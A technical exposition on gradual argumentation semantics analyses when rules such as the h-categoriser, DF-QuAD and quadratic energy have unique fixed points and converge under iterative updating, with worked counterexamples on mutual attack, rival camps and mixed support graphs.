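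With attacks only, updating from the base scores either settles or ends up alternating between two lists of strengths. It cannot enter a longer cycle or vary irregularly. Even if a gap remains between the bounds, Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point inside it, and possibly there are several.

### Self-attack

An argument that attacks itself is the shortest cycle. Its new strength falls as its old strength rises, so the two can be equal at only one value. Self-attack therefore has a single fixed point under all five rules, and the only possible failure is a remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds.

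With a base score of 1, the h-categoriser gives 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/5, 5/8 and so on. These are ratios of successive Fibonacci numbers, and they converge to about 0.618 from both sides. For a base score of $\beta$, the limit is $(\sqrt{1+4\beta}-1)/2$. DF-QuAD's fixed point is $\beta/(1+\beta)$, and each step multiplies the distance from it by $\beta$. With a base score of 1, the distance therefore never shrinks, and the strength alternates between 1 and 0 around a fixed point of 0.5.

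| Fixed point of a self-attacking argument | Base score 0.5 | Base score 0.9 | Base score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted h-categoriser | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| DF-QuAD | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 (updating never arrives) |
| Quadratic energy | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| MLP-based | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Euler-based | 0.43 | 0.86 | 1 |

These values are high by the standards of Dung's theory, which never accepts a self-attacking argument, because no accepted set may contain an attack between its members. The theory does accept an argument whose two attackers each have one attacker, itself unattacked, because both of the argument's attackers are defeated. The h-categoriser gives that argument 0.5, less than the self-attacker's 0.618, so guaranteed convergence doesn't ensure agreement with Dung's theory. *Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2025) argues more generally that the h-categoriser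 doesn't necessarily capture classical acceptance well.

### Why the h-categoriser leaves no gap

Suppose every attacker of an argument shrinks to a fraction $c$ of its strength, with $0<c<1$. If the attackers' total strength was $A$, it is now $cA$, and the argument's own new strength grows by the factor

$$\frac{1+A}{1+cA}<\frac1c ,$$

because $c(1+A)=c+cA$ is less than $1+cA$. Halving all the attackers, for example, always less than doubles their target.

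This is enough to rule out a gap. Arguments with a base score of 0 stay at 0 and affect nothing, so delete them. All the remaining limits are positive. For each argument, divide the lower limit by the upper limit, and let $c$ be the smallest of these ratios, so that $\underline s\ge c\,\bar s$. If there is a gap anywhere, $c$ is below 1. Then, since $F$ reverses order,

$$\bar s=F(\underline s)\le F(c\,\bar s)<\tfrac1c F(\bar s)=\tfrac1c\,\underline s .$$

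Every argument's lower limit is therefore more than $c$ times its upper limit. This contradicts the choice of $c$ as the exact ratio of the two limits for at least one argument. So $c=1$, the limits coincide, and the fixed point is unique.

Philippe Besnard and Anthony Hunter proposed the formula in 2001 for trees of arguments, which have no cycles. Claudette Cayrol and a colleague later extended it to cycles as a system of equations, but did not establish whether the system always had a solution or whether it could have more than one. Pu and colleagues answered both questions for base scores of 1, using essentially the argument above.

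Pu and colleagues follow the ratio from step to step instead of going straight to the limits, so their proof also gives a convergence speed. If $M$ is the largest total attack on any argument, every two steps multiply the shortfall $1-c$ by at most $M/(1+M)$. With in-degrees up to 10, the error is below 0.001 within 144 steps, however many arguments there are. For the five arguments in the table, where the largest in-degree is 3, this worst-case formula gives 48 steps, but about nine are enough.

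Libman, Oren and Yun (2024), in *Abstract Weighted Based Gradual Semantics in Argumentation Theory*, isolate what the proof needs: a map that reverses order and a limit on how much it can grow when its inputs shrink. Any such map has exactly one fixed point, and updating reaches it from every start. Their theorem proves existence as well, without calling on Brouwer. It covers every rule of the form

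$$s_i=\frac{\beta_i}{1+f_i(s)},$$

where $f_i$ is bounded, never negative, never falls when a strength rises, and scales in proportion, so that halving all strengths halves $f_i$. The sum of the attackers' strengths qualifies, as does the strongest attacker alone, or the square root of the sum of squares. For the weighted h-categoriser and two relatives, Libman and colleagues credit the convergence proofs to Amgoud, Doder and Vesic (2022). One relative counts only the strongest attacker, and the other counts first the number of attackers and then their average strength.

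The family includes rules that are hard to justify. One of Libman and colleagues' new examples adds a discounted penalty for attacks from two edges away. An attacker's attacker is normally a defender, so the rule weakens an argument for having defenders, although it still converges.

### Where the scaling argument fails

With attacks only, quadratic energy reduces to $\beta_i/(1+A^2)$. Multiplying the attackers' strengths by $c<1$ raises the result by the factor $(1+A^2)/(1+c^2A^2)$, which is below $1/c$ only if $cA^2<1$. The proof therefore works unchanged as long as no argument's total attack can exceed 1. This is guaranteed if the base scores of each argument's attackers add up to at most 1, which is possible with any number of attackers. The proof fails for larger totals. For example, if $A=3$ and the attackers lose a tenth of their strength, the result rises by about 21%, but the proof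 needs the rise to stay below about 11%.

A gap can then remain between the upper and lower bounds. For example, suppose four rival answers to one question each attack the other three, and all have base scores of 1. Under quadratic energy, their strengths start at 1, drop to 0.1, rise to 0.917, and end up alternating between 0.873 and 0.127, on either side of a fixed point at 0.405. On the same graph, the h-categoriser converges to 0.434.

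The MLP-based rule has the same weakness at higher in-degrees. When eleven arguments, each with a base score of 0.5, all attack one another, their strengths end up alternating between 0.48 and 0.008.

The proof fails for product aggregation for a different reason. Under DF-QuAD, a single attacker of strength 0.9 leaves its target with a tenth of its base score. If the attacker's strength falls by one ninth, to 0.8, the target keeps a fifth, twice as much as before. The proof works only if the rise is at most 12.5%. When an attacker is near full strength, a small change in its strength can have a very large proportional effect on the target, so no bound of the form $1/c$ can hold. The failure of the proof doesn't settle whether DF-QuAD leaves gaps between the upper and lower bounds. For several years researchers hoped that its fixed point was at least unique on attack graphs with base scores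 below 1.

### Social Abstract Argumentation

That hope belongs to a proposal for online debates in which users vote on arguments, which Leite and Martins, in *Social Abstract Argumentation*, put forward in 2011. In its best-studied version, an argument with $v^+$ votes for and $v^-$ against has the base score and strength

$$\beta_i=\frac{v^+}{v^++v^-+\varepsilon},\qquad s_i=\beta_i\prod_{j\in\mathrm{Att}(i)}(1-s_j),$$

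where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The second formula is DF-QuAD without supporters. Leite and Martins proved that a fixed point, which they call a social model, always exists. They proved uniqueness only if each argument's in-degree times its base score is below 1, which is the slope test again, and conjectured that it holds in general.

The conjecture mattered because the system was meant for online debates. Eğilmez, Martins and Leite argue in *Extending social abstract argumentation with votes on attacks* that online communities are unlikely to adopt a debating system unless every debate has exactly one outcome, because people who have put effort into a debate will not readily accept that every argument is true in some solution. The $\varepsilon$ is also there to secure a single outcome. It keeps base scores below 1, which rules out the infinitely many fixed points that occur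 when two arguments with base score 1 attack each other. Eğilmez and colleagues thought that several solutions arose only in such extremely symmetrical cases, and expected any positive $\varepsilon$ to leave just one.

*A note on the uniqueness of models in social abstract argumentation* (Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues, 2017, with Leite among the ten authors) shows that the conjecture is true for up to three arguments and false for four or more. For three arguments that all attack one another, the equations make $s_i(1-s_i)/\beta_i$ the same for all three. This leaves one unknown, which is determined by the only point where a convex curve crosses a straight line.

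The counterexample has two sides of two. Arguments $a$ and $c$ each attack $b$ and $d$, and $b$ and $d$ each attack $a$ and $c$. Each argument has one positive vote, and with $\varepsilon=0.1$ every base score is $1/1.1\approx0.909$. There are three fixed points:

- all four arguments at about 0.366;
- $a$ and $c$ at 0.889, $b$ and $d\,$ at 0.011;
- $b$ and $d\,$ at 0.889, $a$ and $c$ at 0.011.

The bounds explain where the lopsided solutions come from. Simultaneous updating treats all four arguments alike, so it alternates between all four at 0.889 and all four at 0.011 and reaches none of the fixed points. Giving one side the upper limit and the other side the lower limit produces a fixed point, because each side's attackers are all on the other side. The same construction works on any graph that splits into two sides with attacks only between them, so a gap between the bounds on such a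 graph always means at least two fixed points.

The counterexample also works without unanimous votes. On this graph the extra fixed points appear once the common base score exceeds 0.75, so eight votes for each argument and two against are enough. The slope test guarantees uniqueness only below 0.5, so for base scores from 0.5 to 0.75 the fixed point is unique but the test cannot establish this.

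The conjecture's failure also affects an algorithm designed while the question was still open. Correia, Cruz and Leite, in *On the Efficient Implementation of Social Abstract Argumentation*, observed that simultaneous updating often diverges, and proposed updating the arguments one at a time, always using the newest values. The method handles debates with thousands of arguments in well under a second. It converges on the four-argument graph, but the update order determines which arguments win. If the updates start from the base scores and go through the arguments alphabetically, $a$ falls first, and $b$ and $d$ win. Starting with $b$ instead, with the sides swapped throughout, makes $a$ and $c$ win.

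Correia and colleagues also state a false theorem, that their method converges on every attack graph with base scores strictly between 0 and 1. A counterexample is a ring of three pairs of arguments, where both members of each pair attack both members of the next and all base scores are again 0.909. The only fixed point has all six arguments at 0.366, but updating pair by pair from the base scores never reaches it, and each pair ends up alternating between 0.889 and 0.011. The proof follows one cycle at a time and treats the cycle's successive values as a single alternating series with shrinking terms. The series argument doesn't apply because attacks from outside the cycle keep changing the terms. The ring also shows that a gap between the bounds can exist around a unique fixed point in a graph with no self-attack.

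One way to restore uniqueness is to divide all base scores by the number of arguments, solve for the strengths, and multiply the results by the same number. Every graph then passes the slope test, but unrelated arguments affect the ranking. In an example from Amgoud and colleagues' note, an argument on a cycle scores 0.7074 and an argument elsewhere scores 0.7058. Adding 1,000 unconnected arguments reverses their order, as the first then scores 0.9074 and the second 0.97. Dividing by such a large number makes every attack negligible, so both arguments end up close to their base scores.

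## Mutual attack: one verdict or several

The simplest standoff is two claims, X and Y, that attack each other and have no other attackers or supporters. Write $\beta_X$ and $\beta_Y$ for their base scores. Solving each rule's pair of equations gives these fixed points, with X first:

| Semantics | Base scores 1 and 1 | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.99 and 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted h-categoriser | 0.618, 0.618 | 0.600, 0.500 | 0.616, 0.606 |
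| Quadratic energy | 0.682, 0.682 | 0.698, 0.538 | 0.685, 0.667 |
| DF-QuAD | any pair adding up to 1 | 0.643, 0.286 | 0.664, 0.329 |
| MLP-based | 1, 1 | 0.826, 0.636 | 0.975, 0.949 |
| Euler-based | 1, 1 | 0.867, 0.731 | 0.986, 0.971 |

Only DF-QuAD at base scores of 1 has more than one solution. *Graduality in Argumentation* derives the h-categoriser's 0.618 from the equation $x^2+x-1=0$, and states that two arguments that attack each other have equal values under every rule in its family. The second claim is too strong, because the family includes the rule "one minus the attacker's strength", for which 0.3 and 0.7 are also a solution.

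### How far the gap stretches

Subtracting Y's equation from X's shows what each rule does to a difference in base scores:

$$s_X-s_Y=\begin{cases}\beta_X-\beta_Y & \text{h-categoriser}\\[4pt] \dfrac{\beta_X-\beta_Y}{1-s_Xs_Y} & \text{quadratic energy}\\[8pt] \dfrac{\beta_X-\beta_Y}{1-\beta_X\beta_Y} & \text{DF-QuAD.}\end{cases}$$

The h-categoriser weakens both claims but leaves the gap between their strengths equal to the gap between their base scores. Quadratic energy widens the gap by a factor of at most 1.87, because $s_Xs_Y$ cannot exceed $0.682^2$. DF-QuAD has no such limit. It widens the gap by a factor of 3.6 for base scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and by a factor of 34 for 0.99 and 0.98.

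The DF-QuAD factor comes from repeated trips around the cycle. The equations are $s_X=\beta_X(1-s_Y)$ and $s_Y=\beta_Y(1-s_X)$, so the gain of the cycle is $g=\beta_X\beta_Y$. If something pushes X up by $d$, each trip adds $g$ times the previous rise, and the total is $d(1+g+g^2+\dots)=d/(1-g)$. Substituting one equation into the other gives the strengths themselves:

$$s_X=\frac{\beta_X(1-\beta_Y)}{1-\beta_X\beta_Y},\qquad s_Y=\frac{\beta_Y(1-\beta_X)}{1-\beta_X\beta_Y}.$$

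When both base scores are 1, the gain is exactly 1 and the formula becomes 0/0. The two equations are then identical, so their solutions form the line of fixed points that simultaneous updating never reaches.

The formula is easier to read in odds. Write $o=\beta/(1-\beta)$, so that a base score of 0.9 has odds of 9 and 0.8 has odds of 4. Then

$$s_X=\frac{o_X}{1+o_X+o_Y},$$

which gives 9/14 and 4/14 for that pair. Near 1, tiny differences in base score are large differences in odds. In the voting system of Leite and Martins, an argument's odds are its positive votes divided by its negative votes plus $\varepsilon$. Suppose X and Y each have ten positive votes and no negative ones, with $\varepsilon=0.1$. Both end up at 0.498. One vote against Y then moves X to 0.908 and Y to 0.083. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the same vote would have moved them to 0.989 and 0.010.

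This is alarming if base scores are rough ratings, but it makes sense if they are probabilities. Suppose X and Y are independently true with probabilities $\beta_X$ and $\beta_Y$, and we then learn that they cannot both be true. The probability of X becomes the chance that X alone is true, $\beta_X(1-\beta_Y)$, divided by the chance that they are not both true, $1-\beta_X\beta_Y$. DF-QuAD gives the same value. When two nearly certain claims contradict each other, the less doubtful one should win by a clear margin. If both were certain, the new information would be impossible, so we should expect the formula to be undefined there.

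Mossakowski and Neuhaus require the aggregation and influence functions to be continuous to rule out "chaotic behaviour", where small differences in base score lead to widely divergent strengths. Continuity isn't enough to prevent this on a cycle. DF-QuAD's functions are continuous, yet two arguments that attack each other with base scores of 0.999 and 0.99 get strengths of 0.909 and 0.090, and swapping the base scores swaps the strengths.

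### Two camps

Mutual attack can produce several separate fixed points, rather than a line of them, when each side has more than one argument. Suppose each side has $k$ arguments, each argument attacks all $k$ on the other side and none on its own, and every argument has base score $\beta$. Arguments on the same side have the same attackers, so they have the same strength at any fixed point. That leaves two unknowns, $s$ for one side and $t$ for the other. There is always an even fixed point, with $s=t$.

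The counterexample of Amgoud and colleagues is the case $k=2$ under DF-QuAD, with equations $s=\beta(1-t)^2$ and $t=\beta(1-s)^2$. Subtracting them gives

$$s-t=\beta\,(s-t)(2-s-t),$$

so either $s=t$ or $s+t=2-1/\beta$. In the lopsided case, putting the sum back into the equations gives $st=(1/\beta-1)^2$. Two different strengths with this sum and product exist only if $\beta>0.75$. At $\beta=0.9$ the three fixed points are (0.364, 0.364), (0.875, 0.014) and the mirror image (0.014, 0.875).

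The same method works for quadratic energy. The fixed-point equations are $s(1+k^2t^2)=\beta$ and $t(1+k^2s^2)=\beta$, and subtracting one from the other gives $(s-t)(1-k^2st)=0$. A fixed point with $s \neq t$ therefore has $st=1/k^2$ and $s+t=\beta$. This requires $\beta>2/k$, which is impossible for $k=1$ or $2$ because base scores are at most 1. With three arguments on each side ($k=3$) and base scores of 1, the fixed points are (0.404, 0.404), (0.873, 0.127) and (0.127, 0.873).

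### Where the thresholds come from

Both thresholds mark the point where the gain exceeds 1. Start at the even fixed point and raise every argument on one side by a small amount $d$. Under DF-QuAD, each opponent falls by $k\beta(1-s)^{k-1}d$. Since $\beta(1-s)^k=s$ at the fixed point, this equals $d$ times

$$\frac{ks}{1-s}.$$

The gain is the factor by which a small change in one argument's strength is multiplied when it passes to the other argument. The change then passes back, so a full trip around the cycle multiplies it by the square of the gain. If the gain is below 1, the change dies out, but if it is above 1, the change grows and the even fixed point, where both arguments have the same strength, is unstable.

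If the even fixed point is unstable, there must be other fixed points. When a side's strength after a round trip is plotted against its strength before, the curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it. It starts above because a side at 0 returns with positive strength. If the curve crosses the diagonal upwards at the even fixed point, it must also cross downwards somewhere to the left and somewhere to the right.

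For DF-QuAD the gain reaches 1 at $s=1/(k+1)$, which corresponds to a base score of

$$\beta=\frac{(k+1)^{k-1}}{k^k}.$$

This is 1 for $k=1$ and 0.75 for $k=2$. For large camps it is roughly $2.7/k$, whereas the slope test stops guaranteeing uniqueness at $1/k$. The other rules have their own gains:

| Semantics | Gain of one crossing | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | $\frac{ks}{1-s}$ | 0.75 | 0.593 | 0.415 | 0.236 |
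| Quadratic energy | $\frac{2(ks)^2}{1+(ks)^2}$ | none | 0.667 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| MLP-based | $ks(1-s)$ | none | none | 0.603 | 0.282 |
| Euler-based | $k(1-s)\frac{s-\beta^2}{1-\beta^2}$ | none | none | none | none |
| Weighted h-categoriser | $\frac{ks}{1+ks}$ | none | none | none | none |

The numbers are the base scores above which there are three fixed points. The h-categoriser's gain is below 1 for camps of any size, which is consistent with its guaranteed unique fixed point on every attack graph. For quadratic energy, the gain exceeds 1 when the total attack $ks$ on each argument exceeds 1. The scaling proof for attack-only graphs also stops working at that point.

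A gain above 1 shows that lopsided fixed points exist, but in general some could also exist when the gain is 1 or less. The algebra above rules that out for quadratic energy and for DF-QuAD with $k=2$. For larger DF-QuAD camps and for the MLP-based and Euler-based rules, a property of the formulas' curvature, a negative Schwarzian derivative, rules it out and also limits the number of fixed points to three.

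The MLP-based rule also has an upper threshold. With five arguments a side, it has three fixed points only for base scores between about 0.60 and 0.99. Above that range, attacks barely lower the arguments' strength, and both sides stay strong.

The Euler-based rule is the least prone to multiple fixed points. The slope test guarantees a unique fixed point on any graph with in-degree up to 4, but with two equal camps the fixed point stays unique at much higher in-degrees. Lopsided fixed points appear only when each side has about 47 arguments, and then only for base scores near 0.10. They are this rare because the rule's floor of $\beta^2$ leaves strong arguments little room to fall, which keeps the gain small.

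In the DReLU semantics of Alfano and colleagues, an argument with only attackers has strength $\beta-\gamma kt/2$, cut off at 0, so the gain of one crossing is $\gamma k/2$. At their setting $\gamma=1$ with two arguments a side, the gain is 1 and the equations reduce to $s+t=\beta$. Any split of the base score between the two sides is then a fixed point, whatever the base score is. If one side instead has base scores of 0.51 and the other 0.50, the stronger side keeps its 0.51 and the other falls to 0. DF-QuAD has a continuum of fixed points only for a pair with base scores of 1.

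### What updating does with three fixed points

Simultaneous updating from equal base scores reaches none of the three fixed points. As in the counterexample with base scores of 0.909, all the arguments stay equal and end up alternating between the two values in the lopsided fixed points. For DF-QuAD with $k=2$ and $\beta=0.9$, these values are 0.875 and 0.014.

If one side has base scores of 0.90 and the other 0.89, simultaneous updating still makes both sides rise and fall together. Under continuous updating, which Potyka describes with differential equations, each strength moves towards its updated value at a speed equal to the gap between the two. The side with the higher base scores then wins, ending at 0.875 while the other ends at 0.014. Swapping the base scores swaps the result, so a change of 0.01 in each base score changes every argument's final strength by 0.86.

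The side with the higher base score stays ahead throughout continuous updating, because if the two sides' strengths ever became equal, its updated value would be higher and it would pull ahead again. It is ahead at only one of the three fixed points. At the middle one, the side with the lower base score is slightly ahead, at about 0.378 to 0.349. If the base scores are exactly equal, neither side can pull ahead, and continuous updating ends at the unstable fixed point where every argument has strength 0.364.

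The contest has several fixed points only if the sides are nearly balanced. If one side's base scores stay at 0.9 and the other's drop below about 0.819, the fixed point where the weaker side wins disappears. At 0.8 the only fixed point is (0.879, 0.012), and simultaneous updating reaches it too.

The number of attackers affects a claim's final strength, as well as the base scores. Under DF-QuAD, two claims with base scores of 0.9 that attack each other both have a final strength of 0.474. If one gains an ally, also with a base score of 0.9, and the ally and the opponent attack each other, the opponent drops to 0.011 and the allies rise to 0.890. In the same debate, the h-categoriser gives the opponent 0.393 and the allies 0.646.

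### Several rivals without allies

Adding more rival answers, by contrast, doesn't produce several verdicts. Suppose $n$ arguments with the same base score $\beta<1$ all attack one another. Under DF-QuAD, multiplying each argument's equation by $1-s_i$ gives

$$s_i(1-s_i)=\beta\prod_{j=1}^{n}(1-s_j).$$

The right-hand side is the same for every rival, so each strength is either some number $r\le\tfrac12$ or $1-r$. Two rivals cannot both be above one half, because each would force the other below one half. A single rival cannot be above one half either, because its equation would require $1=\beta(1-r)^{n-2}$, and $\beta(1-r)^{n-2}$ is less than 1. All the rivals therefore have the same strength, and there is only one fixed point.

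The other four rules also have a single fixed point here. Under quadratic energy, for instance, subtracting the equations of two rivals with strengths $a$ and $b$ gives

$$(a-b)\,(1+r^2-ab)=0,$$

where $r$ now stands for the total strength of the remaining rivals. The second factor is positive, so $a=b$. In the two-camp graph, an argument gains from its allies because they suppress its attackers without attacking it. Rivals who all attack one another have no such allies. Simultaneous updating can still fail on them, as it did for four rivals under quadratic energy.

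### The same equations in a bacterium

Biologists have built this standoff out of genes. Gardner, Cantor and Collins (2000), in *Construction of a genetic toggle switch in Escherichia coli*, put two genes into a bacterium, each producing a protein that represses the other. Their model of the two protein concentrations is

$$\frac{du}{dt}=\frac{a_1}{1+v^{m}}-u,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=\frac{a_2}{1+u^{n}}-v,$$

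where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the rates of production. The exponents measure cooperativity, which can arise when repressor proteins act in groups.

This model is continuous updating under quadratic energy when both exponents equal 2, and the h-categoriser when both equal 1. The concentration $u$ corresponds to a side's total strength $ks$, and the production rate to its total base score $k\beta$. Gardner and colleagues found that two stable states require balanced production rates and at least one exponent above 1. Likewise, in the argument graphs, the h-categoriser never has several fixed points, and quadratic energy has them only if the two camps are nearly equal and strong enough. For equal camps, the requirement is $k\beta>2$.

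The experiment confirmed the model. Five of the six versions of the switch stayed in whichever state a temporary chemical or heat treatment had put them in. The sixth always returned to the same state, probably because its two sides were unbalanced. In one version, both states lasted the full 22 hours of observation after the treatment ended.

The bacterium's switch is useful because its two stable states let it act as a memory of which treatment came last. With a similar memory, two debates that now have the same arguments and base scores could end with different final strengths, depending on which side was ahead earlier in each.

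### A defect, or a faithful picture of a standoff?

Eğilmez, Martins and Leite treat multiple solutions as a defect because users want their debate to have one outcome. Dung's theory has always allowed more than one. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) uses the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Republican and a Quaker. One argument is that he is not a pacifist because he is a Republican, the other is that he is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, and they attack each other. A preferred extension is a largest possible set of arguments that do not attack one another and that together counterattack all their attackers. This graph has two, each containing one of the arguments. The more cautious grounded extension is empty here, so a sceptical reasoner accepts neither argument.

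*Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man* (2019) lists which Dung-style semantics always give exactly one set of arguments on finite graphs, and credits the underlying analysis to Baumann. The grounded semantics is one of them. The preferred semantics can give several extensions, but the arguments common to all of them always form a single set, so one can get a single answer and still keep the separate extensions.

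At base scores of 1, DF-QuAD's fixed points closely match Dung's extensions. Gabbay and Rodrigues read a strength of 1 as accepted, 0 as rejected and anything in between as undecided. The line of solutions for two mutual attackers then falls into three classes (X accepted, Y accepted, or both undecided), which match the two preferred extensions and the empty one. *Probabilistic Argumentation. An Equational Approach* (Gabbay and Rodrigues, 2015) restates a general result for attack graphs. Every solution of the product equations corresponds to a complete extension (a set that defends itself and contains everything it defends), and every preferred extension corresponds to some solution.

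The two-camp graph with base scores of 1 and $k=2$ has three fixed points, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.382, 0.382), one for each complete extension. Similarly, $n$ mutual rivals with base scores of 1 have $n+1$ fixed points when $n\ge3$, one for each possible winner and one where all are undecided. But fixed points don't always match complete extensions. If $a$ attacks itself, and $a$ and $b$ attack each other, Dung's theory allows both to remain undecided, but the only solution of the equations is $a=0$, $b=1$.

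On this view, the lopsided fixed points at $\beta=0.9$ are graded versions of the two preferred extensions. Each describes a position someone could coherently hold, with one side accepted and the other nearly rejected. The even fixed point, where all four arguments have strength 0.364, does not describe such a position.

When base scores are below 1, however, the number of fixed points depends on the formula as much as on the debate. Dung's theory gives two preferred extensions whether each side has one argument or a hundred. DF-QuAD has one fixed point for a pair, and three for camps of two if the base scores exceed 0.75. Quadratic energy needs camps of three to have three fixed points, the MLP-based rule needs camps of five, and the h-categoriser has only one fixed point whatever the size of the camps. A unique fixed point is therefore no evidence that a debate has been resolved, and three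 fixed points reflect a disagreement already visible in the graph.

Choosing one of the fixed points adds little if the base scores are close, because a winner that depends on whether a rating was 0.89 or 0.90 is only as reliable as the rating's second decimal place. Grossi and Modgil instead choose between competing preferred extensions by making acceptability depend on the numbers of attacks and counterattacks. This can separate a camp of one argument from a camp of two, but it cannot separate equal camps, because their counts are the same.

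Probabilities can give one verdict that still shows the standoff. The 2015 paper by Gabbay and Rodrigues distinguishes giving each argument its own independent probability, which leads to the product equations, from giving probabilities to whole combinations of accepted and rejected arguments. In the four-argument graph with base scores of 0.9, treating the base scores as independent probabilities and conditioning on no two true arguments attacking each other gives each argument a probability of 0.452. Each side has a 0.497 probability of having at least one true argument, and the probability that none of the four is true is 0.005.

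For a pair of claims, this calculation agreed exactly with DF-QuAD. For camps of two, it gives one answer and DF-QuAD gives three. The results differ because DF-QuAD multiplies the opposing claims' chances as if they were independent, although claims in the same camp tend to be true or false together. But the number of combinations doubles with every added argument, so listing them all soon becomes impractical.

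## Attack mixed with support: why stepwise updating can oscillate

Support on its own never makes updating oscillate. If every edge is a support, raising one strength can only raise others, so the update map preserves order. The first update leaves no argument below its base score, so $s^{(1)}\ge s^{(0)}$, and repeated updating gives

$$s^{(0)}\le s^{(1)}\le s^{(2)}\le\dots\le 1.$$

The strengths therefore converge, though the limit can be far above the base scores. Two arguments with base scores of 0.1 that support each other rise to 1 under DF-QuAD, because each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. Under quadratic energy, they converge to 0.111.

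Attacks on their own reverse order, and under the h-categoriser the resulting upper and lower bounds always meet. One might hope that a rule that settles on attacks alone and on supports alone would also settle on a mixture. Mossakowski and Neuhaus show that it need not. They joined the h-categoriser to an existing formula for supports:

$$s_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\beta_i}{1-\alpha_i} & \alpha_i\le 0\\[8pt] \dfrac{\beta_i+\alpha_i}{1+\alpha_i} & \alpha_i>0.\end{cases}$$

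Strengths oscillate when two arguments have base scores of 0.75 and 0.25 and each supports the other and attacks itself. In the first update, the stronger argument has an aggregate of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 and falls to 0.75/1.5 = 0.5. The weaker one has an aggregate of +0.5 and rises to 0.75/1.5 = 0.5. Attack and support now cancel because the strengths are equal, so both arguments return to their base scores and the cycle repeats. The fixed point, at about 0.612 and 0.388, lies between these two states, and updating never reaches it. Any two unequal base scores produce the same kind of alternation. The example needs the self-attacks because without them both strengths would only rise.

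### Two groups that overshoot

Mossakowski and Neuhaus extend this example to a family of graphs. Group A has $k$ arguments with base score $v$, and group B has $k$ arguments with a lower base score $w$. Every argument attacks all members of its own group, including itself, and supports all members of the other group, so every in-degree is $2k$. Potyka tested damping on the smallest case, $k=1$, with base scores of 0.9 and 0.1.

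Its two arguments are $a$ and $b$. Under DF-QuAD, the aggregate of $a$ is $(1-s_a)-(1-s_b)=s_b-s_a$, and the aggregate of $b$ is $s_a-s_b$.

| Step | Strength of $a$ | Strength of $b$ | Aggregate of $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | −0.800 |
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.820 | +0.640 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.036 | −0.928 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 0.935 | +0.870 |
| Fixed point | 0.643 | 0.357 | −0.286 |

In the first step, $a$ loses 80% of its strength and $b$ moves 80% of the way to 1. This overshoots the fixed point so far that $b$ is now much stronger than $a$, and the next step pushes both arguments back past where they started. The swings grow until the pair alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

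The size of the overshoot depends only on the difference in base scores, $D$. When $a$ leads $b$ by $d>0$, its next lead is $D-(1+D)d$. The fixed point is at $d=D/(2+D)$, and each step near it multiplies the distance from it by $-(1+D)$, which is −1.8 here. Since $1+D$ exceeds 1 whenever the base scores differ, DF-QuAD never settles on this graph from unequal base scores. Even base scores of 0.51 and 0.49 end in full swings between 0 and 1, though these take thousands of steps to build up.

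Quadratic energy overshoots less. With base scores of 0.9 and 0.1, it eventually alternates between (0.885, 0.115) and (0.565, 0.435), on either side of a fixed point at (0.736, 0.264). With base scores of 1 and 0, it alternates between (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). The DReLU semantics also does this at $\gamma=1$, and Alfano and colleagues report the same values for an example with in-degree 2. Their example converged at $\gamma=2/3$, although their theorem guarantees convergence only for $\gamma$ below 1/2 or 1/3, depending on the version.

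This graph has only one fixed point, unlike two camps that attack each other. Under DF-QuAD with $k=1$, and under any rule that uses sums, the next lead falls as the current lead rises, so only one lead can stay the same after an update. Simultaneous updating fails to reach that fixed point.

### The same oscillation without self-attack

The oscillation doesn't require arguments that attack themselves, which few people make. Suppose two sides in a debate each have a strong argument with base score 0.9 and a weak one with base score 0.1. Each side's two arguments support each other, while the two strong arguments attack each other, and so do the two weak ones. Each argument has one attacker as strong as itself, so DF-QuAD produces exactly the strengths in the table. The strong arguments collapse while the weak ones rise, and then the reverse happens.

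The strengths still end up swinging between 0 and 1 if the sides are made slightly unequal by changing one strong argument's base score to 0.85. This version of the graph also has fixed points where both arguments on one side have strength 1 and both on the other have strength 0, but updating from the base scores doesn't reach those either.

### Why no rule based on sums can always settle

Mossakowski and Neuhaus turn the two-group graph into a general proof. Write $\iota(\alpha,\beta)$ for the strength that the influence function gives an argument with aggregate $\alpha$ and base score $\beta$. If the aggregate is a plain sum, the first update gives the two groups the strengths

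$$a_1=\iota\big(-k(v-w),\,v\big),\qquad b_1=\iota\big(k(v-w),\,w\big).$$

Their Theorem 18 states that updating diverges if $b_1\ge a_1$, that is, if group B catches up with group A in one step. In that case, group A's second aggregate, $k(b_1-a_1)$, is at least 0, so its strength returns to $v$ or above. Group B's strength likewise returns to $w$ or below. The gap between the groups is now at least as wide as it was at the start, so the third update pushes at least as hard as the first, and $a_3\le a_1$. By induction,

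$$\dots\le a_3\le a_1<v\le a_2\le a_4\le\dots$$

Group A's strength is never below $v$ after an even number of steps and never above $a_1$ after an odd number, so it cannot converge. In attack-only graphs, the strengths after even and odd steps move closer together, but here they stay apart or move further apart.

Updating can oscillate even when the condition fails. Under quadratic energy with base scores of 0.9 and 0.1, group B reaches only 0.451 in the first step while group A is still at 0.549, yet the strengths never converge.

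By Theorem 19, every influence function that meets the basic conditions satisfies $b_1\ge a_1$ for some choice of $v$, $w$ and $k$. Any $w$ strictly between 0 and 1 and any positive aggregate $\varepsilon$ will work if $v=\iota(\varepsilon,w)$, the strength to which that aggregate raises $w$, and the groups of $k$ arguments are large enough that $k(v-w)\ge\varepsilon$. The first update then takes group B to at least $v$ and group A below $v$. For the MLP-based rule with $w=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, this gives $v\approx0.622$, and five arguments in each group are enough.

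Together, the two theorems prove that no semantics that meets the basic conditions and uses plain sums converges on every graph (Theorem 20). This is because a sum has no limit on its gain. Each extra pair of arguments, one in each group, gives every argument one more attacker and one more supporter. A given change in strength then changes the sum by more, while the influence function stays the same. With enough pairs, the update overshoots, however weakly the influence function responds to the sum. Only an influence function that doesn't respond to the aggregate at all would avoid this.

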